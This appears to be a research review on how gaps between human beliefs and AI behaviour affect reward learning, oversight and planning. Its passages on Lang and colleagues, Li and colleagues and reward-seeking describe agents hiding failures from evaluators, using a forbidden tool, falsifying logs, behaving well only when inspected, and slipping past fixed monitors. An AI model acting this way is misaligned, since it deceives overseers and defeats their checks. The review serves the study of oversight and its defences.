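Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's average overestimation error is higher than under the reference policy, and its runs look better on average.
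- **Overjustification:** the agent's average underestimation error is lower than under the reference policy, but its true average return is lower too. The agent pays too much to make a good impression.

The agent that hides its errors shows deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 9.9, which averages 4.95 per run, and never overestimates the honest agent. Deceptive inflation occurs whenever training favours behaviour that leaves the evaluator with a false belief, even if the agent does not intend to deceive.

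A second example from the same paper can produce either failure, depending on how much the evaluator trusts the agent. The agent has to install the Python package NumPy. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as a skipped one. A verbose setting shows that the installation succeeded but fills the log with text the user doesn't want. A quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, a failure −1 and a skipped installation 0, and an attempted installation has a 50% chance of success.

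| Policy | True average return | As it looks to an evaluator who gives 90% to a quiet success | As it looks to an evaluator who gives 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install quietly | **2.0** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.5** |
| Skip it | 0 | **4.5** | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator trains the agent to skip the work, while the suspicious one trains it to produce long logs. The quiet installation doesn't look best at any level of trust, because skipping the installation always produces the same clean log without risking a visible failure.

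Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy RLHF selects is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The selected policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. That policy must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

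The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator follows the logistic rule, and that the program has unlimited comparisons and treats them as if the evaluator had seen everything. It also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned return. Real evaluators are less consistent, but the researchers don't expect this to improve the results. The theorem doesn't establish how often RLHF goes wrong, since the policy that looks best can also be the best one.

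### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the program were given B, it could use the second choice formula to search for returns that explain the evaluator's choices, given the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on their two examples with a simulated evaluator. In four settings where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy, the version given the evaluator's beliefs learned the right one in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not determine the returns.

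The installation example shows why knowing B may not be enough. Let a be the value of a success and b the value of a hidden failure. Clean logs reveal only that

0.9a + 0.1b = 3.9

The true values, a = 5 and b = −6, fit this equation. So do a = 3 and b = 12, and an agent trained on those values would prefer hidden failures to successes. The ramp in the previous section had the same problem, because one rating could not determine two unknowns. In general, any change to the returns leaves all the evaluator's choices the same if it averages to zero under their beliefs for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

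As with the ramp, a different kind of observation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator sees one run with its hidden errors revealed and values it at −6. Then b = −6, and the equation gives a = 5.

It is unrealistic to suppose that people hold a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Patrick Forré therefore use features in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, such as "the code is valid" or "the code has a security flaw". Their belief model has four parts:

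- a list of features that matter to the evaluator
- a function that gives the features each run really has
- a function that gives the features the evaluator believes are present when they see an observation
- the set of reward weights the evaluator might have, where a weight says how good or bad a feature is.

The true return is the weighted sum of the real features, and the feedback is the same sum computed from the features the evaluator believes are present. Given the model and the feedback, the program solves for the weights.

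Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a security flaw −5. An evaluator misses the flaw in one program and gives it 2, then notices a flaw in another and gives it −3. Ordinary reward learning, which treats both flaws as seen, would average the two cases and value a flaw at −2.5. Learning with the belief model accounts for the missed flaw, so it estimates the value of a flaw from the second score alone and correctly infers −5. If the evaluator had noticed no flaws, the feedback would be consistent with any value for them, including a positive one.

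Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback determines the return of every possible run. This holds if the features of every run are a weighted combination of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations they see. In practice, the evaluator must sometimes notice each kind of flaw that can occur, but need not notice it every time.

### When the belief model is only approximate

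Nobody can write down an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model can replace the true one. A model covers the true belief model if, for any weights the evaluator might have, the covering model has weights that give the same return for every run and the same feedback for every observation. Its features can be quite different from the evaluator's. If the covering model is also complete, the program can use it to recover the correct returns.

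They illustrate this with a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from only one side and doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. A model that treats every orientation as a separate situation can still cover the evaluator's beliefs, but the feedback then leaves some of the returns undetermined. If the model also requires rotated and mirrored scenes to have the same reward, the feedback determines the returns. A more flexible model is therefore more likely to cover the evaluator's beliefs, but it leaves more for the feedback to determine.

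Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large AI model, using its internal activity as the features. One copy would read the complete run, and another would represent what the evaluator understands. The second copy could be the same model shown only what the evaluator saw, the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. The program would learn the reward weights from the second copy and apply them to the first. Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they note that a prompt might change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. The second copy would then still contain knowledge the evaluator lacks.

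Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. In the installation example, suppose the program has the correct value for a hidden failure, −6, but assumes the evaluator's suspicion is 20% instead of 10%. It would infer that a success is worth about 6.4 instead of 5, but would still rank the outcomes correctly.

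The learner can also be wrong about what happened. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a program that doesn't see the true state either. It estimates the state from observations, using dynamics it has learned from data, so an error in the dynamics can affect every later estimate. They bound the error in the learned reward by three terms: one for the limited number of comparisons, one for the wrong dynamics, and one for a correction that keeps the calculation stable. With their choice of correction, the bound has roughly the form

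error in the reward ≤ C₁/√N + C₂√ε

where N is the number of comparisons, ε the average error in the estimated states, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the task. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Once N is large compared with 1/ε, effort is probably better spent on improving the dynamics. This is an upper limit, so the real error may be much smaller. The result also requires old errors in the state estimates to fade over time, which may not happen when the system is nearly deterministic. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the theory assumes that people's choices reflect correct beliefs about the state given the observations. It therefore doesn't cover an evaluator who trusts clean logs too much.

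### Language models with a forbidden shortcut

The belief-model results come from small constructed examples. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the other remedy on language models, giving evaluators a fuller view of what the agent did. They argue that handwritten belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

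In their search task, agents answered factual questions and had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not the agent had used the tool. The researchers then tried to reverse the effects of this training with different monitors. The table shows how often the agents used the forbidden tool.

| Training | Gemma 3 (4B) | Qwen3 (4B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
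| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on the task | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| Fixed monitor that writes a critique | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Critique monitor trained along with the agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The monitor in the last row reads the complete run, identifies any problematic behaviour, quotes the evidence and explains the connection. The agent loses reward only if a separate verifier confirms that the quotation appears in the run and supports the finding. Agents trained with this monitor answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 16% to 33% before training. Agents trained to look for deception in their own reasoning also stopped using the tool, but answered fewer questions correctly (0% to 27%).

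The fixed critique monitor could also read the complete run, so access to the record was not enough. Li and colleagues found that agents under a fixed verdict monitor used the tool less at first, then returned to it. Their explanation is that the agent eventually produces wording the monitor doesn't catch, earns a reward for it, and repeats it. Checking the monitor also mattered. Without the check on quotations, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the tool in 99.9% of cases.

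A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, worked just as well on the 8-billion-parameter agent. This is encouraging for supervising agents that are more capable than their supervisors. However, the offence was easy to recognise because each use of the tool appeared in the record. A mistaken judgement or a subtle security flaw would be harder to find.

Li and colleagues write that training for success alone drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures show this only for the search task. In a role-playing task where the agent had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive, deception fell after this training in two of the three models, from 69% to 31% in the largest. The experiment also had no human evaluators, so it shows the effect of leaving part of a run out of the reward but doesn't test what people believe about the part they can't see.

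Agents can also respond to what they believe about the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning. The researchers led each version to believe that its grader rewarded either completing the task or being honest. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The difference was much larger for the late version, whose rate fell to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A similar difference appeared in a task where the model could falsify a log. A model like this might behave well only when it expects a full inspection, so tests announced as inspections could make its behaviour look better than it is.

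### Showing evaluators more, or modelling what they believe

If evaluators are shown more, nobody needs to know what they would otherwise have assumed. But occasional checks may not be enough. If the installation evaluator sees the complete record in half of the comparisons between a hidden and an honest failure, and only the log in the rest, they will still prefer the hidden failure about 63% of the time (the average of 0.27 with the complete record and 0.9999 with only the log). If the program pools all the answers, it will keep learning that hiding is better until the evaluator sees the complete record in more than about 68% of comparisons.

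The same checks are far more useful if the program records what the evaluator saw each time. It can then learn the value of a hidden failure from the comparisons with full records and stop treating approval of a clean log as approval of hiding errors. This very simple belief model requires no estimate of the evaluator's suspicion. Estimating that suspicion would let the program also use the cheaper comparisons with partial records to learn about successes. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing expensive full views with cheap partial ones, though they didn't test how many of each are needed.

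A complete record doesn't help an evaluator who can't understand it. In Lang and Forré's security example, the evaluator can read all the code but still misses the flaw. A belief model could correct for that, but only if someone knows which flaws the evaluator misses. One way to find out is to plant known flaws and count how many the evaluator notices, which also provides the varied feedback the theory requires.

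The same blind spot can also affect how an agent learns to answer when evaluators ask it what happened. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an agent can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes in training, every sufficiently capable and robust agent will learn to give the answers the evaluation would mark as right, even where they are false. For example, an evaluator who takes clean logs as proof of success would mark "the installation worked" as correct after a hidden failure. When a fact can be checked independently, such as by having a program try to load the installed package, giving the evaluator the result is safer than relying on the log or the agent's answer.

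## Carrying out instructions that rest on false beliefs

Most people who want something from an agent give it an instruction rather than rate its behaviour. They choose the instruction by imagining what the agent will do with it, and what they imagine depends on M_H. If M_H is wrong, they can write exactly the instruction they intended and still get behaviour they didn't want.

Suppose the person in the delivery example is sending paper documents on a rainy day and wants them to stay dry. They tell the robot to be as quick as possible, which amounts to a reward of −1 per minute. In M_H the corridor is the fastest route, so this reward keeps the robot indoors. But the corridor is blocked. The lift is working this time, but it is slow, so that route takes 14 minutes, while the courtyard takes 12. In M_A the same reward therefore sends the robot across the courtyard in the rain. A reward of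 −1 per minute and −20 for going outdoors would have kept the documents dry in both models, but the person had no reason to add the penalty because they didn't expect the robot to go outdoors.

### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan built a formal framework around this problem, which they call expectation alignment. It treats a reward function as a means of getting behaviour that the person already has in mind. The framework describes that behaviour by how often the agent visits each state. For a policy π, this is

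x^π(s) = Σ_t γ^t · P(S_t = s)

or the expected number of visits to s, with later visits counting for less. The expectation set is a list of limits on these numbers. In the delivery example it contains x(courtyard) = 0 and x(office) > 0. Nobody needs to have such numbers in their head, as long as their wishes can be written this way.

Three definitions follow.

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the person thinks the agent might choose under it meets all the expectations in M_H.
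- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal under it in M_A breaks an expectation.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in M_A.

The reward of −1 per minute is human-sufficient but misspecified. The lift route is expectation-aligned, although it earns less reward than the courtyard route. The framework treats the reward only as evidence of what the person expects, so whether a policy is expectation-aligned doesn't depend on how much reward it earns.

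If people were asked for the expectation set itself, the full list could be very long, and they would leave out anything they thought could not happen. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot that jumps onto a table.

### Two switches

The delivery example has a reward that works in both models, but Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that such a reward does not always exist. Their example is the supervisor from the start of this report, who confuses two switches.

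| Action | Result in M_H | Result in M_A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press switch 1 | Safe end state | Unsafe end state |
| Press switch 2 | Unsafe end state | Safe end state |

The supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one. In this framework, each reward is assigned to an action in a given state, and the agent can't act after it reaches an end state. The reward function therefore consists of two numbers, r₁ for pressing switch 1 and r₂ for pressing switch 2.

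The reward is human-sufficient only if switch 1 is the best choice in M_H, which requires r₁ > r₂. The agent reaches the safe state in M_A only if it prefers switch 2, which requires r₂ > r₁. No reward meets both conditions. Allowing the supervisor to overlook ties doesn't help, because if r₁ = r₂, switch 1 is still one of the agent's optimal choices and leads to the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward. This is a problem for methods such as inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. That method treats the reward someone wrote as a clue to the one they really want, then has the agent maximise its estimate of the reward they want.

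However, the proof depends on rewarding the switches. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. The supervisor would expect the agent to press switch 1, and the agent would press switch 2, but it would still reach the safe state. Rewarding outcomes is therefore better than rewarding steps wherever possible.

Rewarding a robot for being in certain states can also fail. Suppose the robot has to get a parcel logged at the front desk and then take it to the office. It earns d for each time step it spends at the desk and f for reaching the office, which ends the run. Each move takes one time step, and γ is 0.9.

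In M_H every route passes the desk, and the robot can wait there indefinitely. From the desk, waiting forever is worth 10d and going on to the office is worth d + 0.9f, so the robot goes on only if f > 10d. In M_A the robot cannot wait at the desk, but a side door leads straight from the storeroom to the office. Taking the side door is worth 0.9f and going past the desk is worth 0.9d + 0.81f, so the robot passes the desk only if f < 10d. The two conditions conflict, so again no reward works in both models.

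If the reward could also penalise actions, a penalty for using the side door would solve this. But the person doesn't know that the robot can use that door, so they would not think to include the penalty. They expect the robot to visit the desk and reach the office, and these expectations apply unchanged in both models. This is a good reason for an agent to infer the expectations behind a reward before acting on the reward.

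### Inferring expectations from a reward

People reward steps that they think will help as well as the outcomes they want, so an agent can't reliably treat states with high rewards as goals and states with low rewards as forbidden. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. The risk arises when the agent can rarely reach the states that people value in themselves but can keep returning to states that are useful only as steps towards them.

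Mechergui and Sreedharan instead work out what behaviour the reward would produce in M_H. They assume that M_H is known, that the person expects the agent to plan optimally, and that each of the person's expectations is that the agent will either visit a state or avoid it. Their algorithm uses the fact that, if the reward is human-sufficient, every optimal policy in M_H visits all the goal states and no forbidden states.

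1. For each state, search the optimal policies in M_H for one that visits it. If there is none, the state is a candidate forbidden state.
2. For each state, search the optimal policies in M_H for one that never visits it. If there is none, the state is a candidate goal state.
3. Search M_A for a policy that avoids all the candidate forbidden states and visits all the candidate goal states.
4. If there is no such policy, ask the person about a state that causes a conflict: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" A yes makes the requirement firm and a no removes it. Then return to step 3.

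The process ends when the program finds a policy or when the firm requirements turn out to be impossible to meet together.

Each search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies x(s, a), which must satisfy a balance condition in every state:

Σ_a x(s, a) = [1 if s is the starting state] + γ Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s)

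This says that the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. Steps 1 and 2 use the dynamics in M_H and add the condition that the policy earns the highest possible return. Step 3 uses the dynamics in M_A and gives each candidate state a number d_s ≥ 0 that measures how badly the policy breaks the requirement. The program minimises the sum of these numbers, subject to

x(s) = d_s for each candidate forbidden state

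x(s) + d_s ≥ ε for each candidate goal state

If every d_s is 0, the policy meets all the requirements. Otherwise, the states with positive values are the ones to ask about.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's paper has 0 where the second condition above has ε. Since neither x(s) nor d_s can be negative, every policy meets the condition as printed, including one that leaves the robot in the storeroom forever. The paper's definition of a goal state requires x(s) > 0, and linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, so the condition seems to need a small positive threshold. The same correction applies to the version for goals that the person has confirmed. The threshold can't be too small, because the resulting policy may choose actions at random, and a robot that only occasionally sets off for the office could meet a tiny threshold.

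In the delivery example, the only optimal policy in M_H takes the corridor, so the lift and the courtyard are candidate forbidden states, and the corridor and the office are candidate goals. No policy in M_A meets all four requirements because the corridor is blocked. Suppose the robot asks first whether it has to go through the corridor, then whether it has to avoid the lift, and the person says no to both. The lift route now meets the remaining requirements, so the documents stay dry after two questions, even though nobody mentioned rain.

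The robot would take the lift even if the documents were in a waterproof bag and the faster courtyard route would do no harm. The algorithm doesn't use the reward after step 2, so it doesn't look for the fastest acceptable policy. Adding that search as a final step would be an easy improvement.

People may also expect something other than the optimal plan, so Mechergui and Sreedharan extend the method to a person who might expect any policy that is good enough. A state is then possibly forbidden if at least one of those policies avoids it, and possibly a goal if at least one visits it. Both lists grow, so the agent will probably have to ask more questions.

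### Tests with simulated people

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, with five random versions of each grid size. The simulated person wanted the robot to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. This person had a slightly wrong map and answered every question correctly. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| Grid world | The simulated person's mistake | Grid size | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
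| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Wrong about the obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Thinks some doors are off limits | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Wrong about where the puddles are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Wrong about which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

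The algorithm asked about only a small fraction of the 121 states in an 11 × 11 grid. Minimax-regret querying, another method that asks questions, solved no problems within the 30-minute limit.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers replaced the inference step of inverse reward design with a simple rule that rewarded every candidate goal and penalised every candidate forbidden state. This version could not ask questions, so it had to treat all the candidates as real. The comparison shows the value of asking questions, but it provides little evidence about the original method. The new algorithm broke no expectations, but this follows from its design if M_H and the answers are correct.

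That condition is hard to meet with real people. An agent would have to learn M_H from data, with the difficulties described in "Estimating a person's beliefs from actions and ratings", and an error in its estimate can stop it from asking a question it needs to ask. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the person knows about the blocked corridor and the slow lift. The courtyard is then the best route in its estimate of M_H, so it concludes that the person expects it to go outdoors and carries the documents through the rain without asking. Real people would also have to understand each question. "Do I need to avoid the lift?" is easy to answer, but a question about one square of a grid may not be, and few people would put up with a dozen questions about one errand.

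### Learning from a plan the agent cannot carry out

People sometimes give an agent a plan as well as a goal. The earlier paper *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a household robot whose owner asks for a cup of tea made with good leaves. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor, so the owner suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The owner doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

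The plan is useless as a set of directions but still useful as evidence. The robot can simulate it in M_H and see what the owner thinks the result would be. If G is the stated goal and G* the full goal, then

G ⊆ G* ⊆ everything true at the end of the plan in M_H

Here, the final state includes "tea made", "good leaves used" and "ladder used". If the robot can bring about everything in that state, it can do so without asking. Otherwise, it has to find out which of those facts matter.

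Asking the owner "Is tea all you want?" wouldn't work, because people leave out things they can't imagine going differently, such as the tea containing water. The robot can instead ask about one fact at a time, such as whether the owner would mind if it didn't use good leaves.

To choose the question, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the goal:

p(f is in G*) ∝ exp(−β · |cost of the owner's plan − cost of the best plan in M_H for G and f|)

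β sets how closely the robot assumes people keep to the cheapest plan. Fetching a ladder is wasted effort if any tea will do, but makes sense if the owner wants the good leaves. Adding "good leaves used" to the goal explains the effort, so that fact becomes more likely. The method also considers which facts the robot can't achieve, since a yes to one of those settles that the task is impossible. In ten runs of this example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions.

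Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. In each, they deleted one fact from the stated goal and created M_H by deleting some preconditions and effects. In 13 of the problems, the robot could achieve everything the person expected and asked no questions. In the others it often asked many, and one problem about planetary rovers, with 55 candidate facts, needed 29.3 questions on average. Only the final state counts in this method, so anything the person cares about along the way would also have to be written into the goal.

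Both methods need one exact M_H. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) assumes only a set of models that the person might have. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and may be looking forward to it. They don't mention this because they think every route goes that way.

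Tulli and colleagues use the term "bottleneck" for a state that every successful route passes through. Their program finds the bottlenecks in each possible M_H and treats them all as potential unstated goals. It then works out which of them the agent can visit in a single plan, and asks questions until it either finds a plan that covers the person's real goals or establishes that none exists. It asks first about bottlenecks the agent can't reach, because a yes to one of those shows that no plan will work and ends the search, and because the agent would have to ask about them eventually.

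On 8 × 8 grids this took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. The exception was the four-room grid, where both approaches took 3.2. These people were simulated too, and Tulli and colleagues leave user studies for future work. Their method also misses wishes that aren't bottlenecks. In the delivery example, the person knows about the courtyard and has left it out because it seemed too slow, so a search for bottlenecks would not reveal that they want the robot to stay indoors.

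### Flawed requests to coding agents

Users of language-model agents usually type a request, and nobody writes down M_H. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, had software experts assess users' instructions in 100 conversations from SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. In 47 conversations, the instruction was incomplete (24), incorrect (14) or both (9). The experts attributed 25 of these 47 cases to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences or assumptions.

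Doing exactly what the user asked would not have completed the task in any of the 47 cases. The agents still followed the instruction literally in 22 cases. In 16, they asked for clarification but did not question the user's view of the problem. They recognised the gap and acted to close it in only 9 cases (19.1%).

The 47% figure is probably too high for requests in general, because the researchers sampled only conversations with more than eight turns, and easy tasks tend to end sooner. An incomplete request also doesn't prove that the user believed something false. The 23 requests that contained an error are more relevant here.

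A belief can also become false after someone has written it down. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line that tells the agent to use print() for progress messages. The line is worded as a command, but it describes the code as it was when the line was written. If the team later switches to another method, the command stays in the file even though it no longer matches the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds the file to the conversation with a note that the agent must follow it exactly. The agent sees the current code only when it opens the relevant files, so it reads the outdated instruction before the evidence against it, and the note gives the instruction more authority than that evidence.

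### Testing whether agents notice a false belief

Ruan and colleagues then built a benchmark, also called BASIS, from 390 cases in which a request rests on a false belief. In one example, a program stops with a missing-module error, and the user asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it would not fix the error.

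The cases cover software (100), personal preferences (120), education (100) and culture (70). The researchers took the facts of each case from existing datasets and used a language model to write the user's false belief, what the user had seen, the request, and ten turns of earlier interaction. The model under test receives the request, what the user had seen, and zero, five or ten of those turns, but not the true state or the user's belief. Another language model scores each answer by the percentage of checklist items the answer covers. On a sample of 300, its scores for solutions matched those of human experts 83% of the time.

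The researchers compared two ways of asking the model for a solution. In one, it only had to help the user, while in the other it first had to state what the user believed and what kind of person they were, and then use this in its answer. The table shows solution scores averaged over the four subject areas.

| Model | Asked only to help | Asked to infer the user's beliefs first | The same, with ten earlier turns |
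| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Asking models about the user's beliefs improved every model's average score. Telling them only to reason step by step helped much less, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0 that way. Giving models the user's true belief generally improved their answers, while giving them beliefs from unrelated cases made their answers worse, so what a model infers about the user seems to matter.

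Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. The instructions for writing the checklists require an answer to explicitly refute any misconception. A model that has been told to describe the user's beliefs is more likely to mention the misconception, so it could gain points without proposing a better fix.

The earlier turns made a much larger difference than the prompt. They show what the user has already tried and what happened, which is evidence about the real problem as well as about the user's beliefs. A real coding agent can collect such evidence itself. In the Python example, it could check which environment is active before reinstalling anything. The models in this test could only read what they were given, so their scores without earlier turns probably underestimate what an agent with tools could do.

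Training also helped. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for identifying the user's belief, describing the user and solving the problem. With ten earlier turns, its solution score on software cases rose from 25.7 to 33.7. In one case, a developer believed that a database tool was misreading the paths to its security certificates and asked for code to convert the paths. The original model agreed and suggested how to convert them. The trained model found that the certificate settings never reached the tool. The researchers chose this example for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

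An agent that second-guesses its user can itself be mistaken. *Failure as a Process* (2026) looked for the decisive error in failed runs of command-line coding agents. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its environment. An agent that finds a conflict between the request and its own understanding of the situation should therefore test its own assumptions first, ideally with a command that changes nothing. The section "Permissions and confirmation when the gap remains" covers whether it should then ask the user or go ahead.

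### Guessing what users leave unsaid

A request can also leave out something the user wants without resting on any false belief. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well models anticipate such unstated wishes. Despite its title, the paper is separate from Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework and doesn't model what users believe about the AI.

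Their benchmark, ExpectBench, contains 12,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues used a language model to extract expectations from each user's follow-up messages, reasoning that people's corrections reveal what they had hoped for. This gave 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per conversation. For example, one user asked for descriptions of six countries in a fantasy game, and their later messages showed that they also wanted to know which countries were neighbours and which real civilisations could serve as inspiration.

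The researchers gave six models the original requests and had GPT-4o rate how well the answers met each expectation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). GPT-4o itself had the highest average, 2.72, and the five others, all small open models, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. In a separate test, the models listed what the user would expect before seeing any follow-up. With ten guesses per request, the best model covered only about 40% of the real expectations.

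These scores are weak evidence about current agents. All six models are old or small, and the benchmark leaves out coding and mathematics. The way Li and colleagues collected the expectations also makes low scores likely. A wish that ChatGPT's first answer had already met would rarely appear in a follow-up, so the benchmark mostly contains wishes that ChatGPT had missed.

Some expectations may not have existed when the user wrote the request. One user who wanted a cover letter found the second version "a bit grandiose" and asked for more fun, then complained that the next version was too excited. The user seems to have discovered the right tone by reading drafts, so a model could hardly have predicted it from the request.

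Li and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers with a method called LENS. A small model reads the request and produces a numerical summary of what the user probably expects. A trained connecting layer then passes this summary to the main model, which stays unchanged. The average score rose from 2.17 to 2.37 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 2.39 to 2.50 for Mistral (7B). Even with LENS, the typical answer only partly met the user's unstated expectations, so for tasks like the cover letter, showing the user a quick first draft may reveal more about what they want than further inference from the request.

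## Behaving as people expect without becoming unsafe

An agent that can estimate what a person expects can also try to do it, even when another plan is better in M_A. Behaviour is explicable when it is close to what the person expects, given M_H, and explicable planning searches for such behaviour. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. The car's sensors and steering make this safe, but a passenger who assumes it has a human driver's abilities will think it reckless. An explicable car would change lanes gradually and take slightly longer.

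A robot that behaves as people expect avoids surprising them without an explanation, which helps when the person is too busy to listen or the robot can't send a message. But people sometimes expect it to do something unsafe.

### Distance from the expected plan

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed choosing the plan π that minimises

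cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

where cost(π) is the plan's cost in M_A, π_H is the plan the person expects, and dist measures how different the two plans are. The weight α sets how much performance the agent gives up to be explicable. Their example is a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may cost it least. Suppose breaking the bulbs costs 1 and has a distance of 1 from the expected plan, while going to the switch costs 3 and has a distance of 0. The robot uses the switch once α is above 2.

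Their method doesn't need a written version of M_H. People label each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve. A program learns to predict these labels, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get one. If a rover moves back to the square it has just left, for no visible reason, that move gets no label.

Kulkarni and colleagues do start from a written M_H, and they compare plans in three ways:

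- action distance: of all the actions that appear in either plan, the share that appear in only one
- causal-link distance: the same share for links in which one action brings about a fact that the next action needs
- state-sequence distance: how much the states differ at each step, on average.

A lane change shows why it helps to measure the distance between plans in more than one way. People expect a car to signal and then move left, and the move takes three actions in this simulation. If the car moves first and signals afterwards, the action distance is 0, because both plans contain the same actions. But the car's position and signal both differ from what people expect after each of the first three of the four actions. If the state consists of only the position and the signal, the state-sequence distance is 3/4.

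Twenty licensed drivers marked each action in a simulated car's plans as explicable or not. A program then learned to predict the share of explicable actions in a plan from the three distances, and the planner used this predicted score to search for more explicable plans. Ten people consistently scored the resulting plans higher than the most efficient plans on 13 new driving problems. In seven of those problems, the explicable plan was less efficient.

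In a second experiment, a robot had to deliver a drink and an electronic device. Carrying both on one tray was most efficient, but the cup might tip over onto the device. The explicable plan took separate trips, and nine people scored such plans higher. The penalty for the risky combination was higher in M_H than in M_A, so behaving as people expected also made the robot safer.

Conforming to people's expectations can also lead a robot to choose a plan that is best in neither its own model nor theirs. Sreedharan and colleagues show this with the rescue robot whose commander has an outdated map. Both models include a path full of rubble, which the robot can clear with a lot of effort. The robot can't follow the plan the commander expects, so its most explicable option is to clear the rubble.

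### Explicable policy search

Comparing two fixed plans isn't enough when actions have uncertain results, because the same policy can lead to many different runs. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, therefore compare the probabilities of whole runs. Let p_A(τ) be the probability that the agent produces run τ, and p_H(τ) the probability of that run according to the person's model. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

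E[Σ γ^t · r_A(s_t, a_t)] − λ · D(p_A ‖ p_H)

Here r_A is the reward function the designers wrote and λ is a weight. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p_A(τ)/p_H(τ)) over the agent's runs. It is 0 if the two distributions match, and it grows as the agent does more things that the person thinks unlikely.

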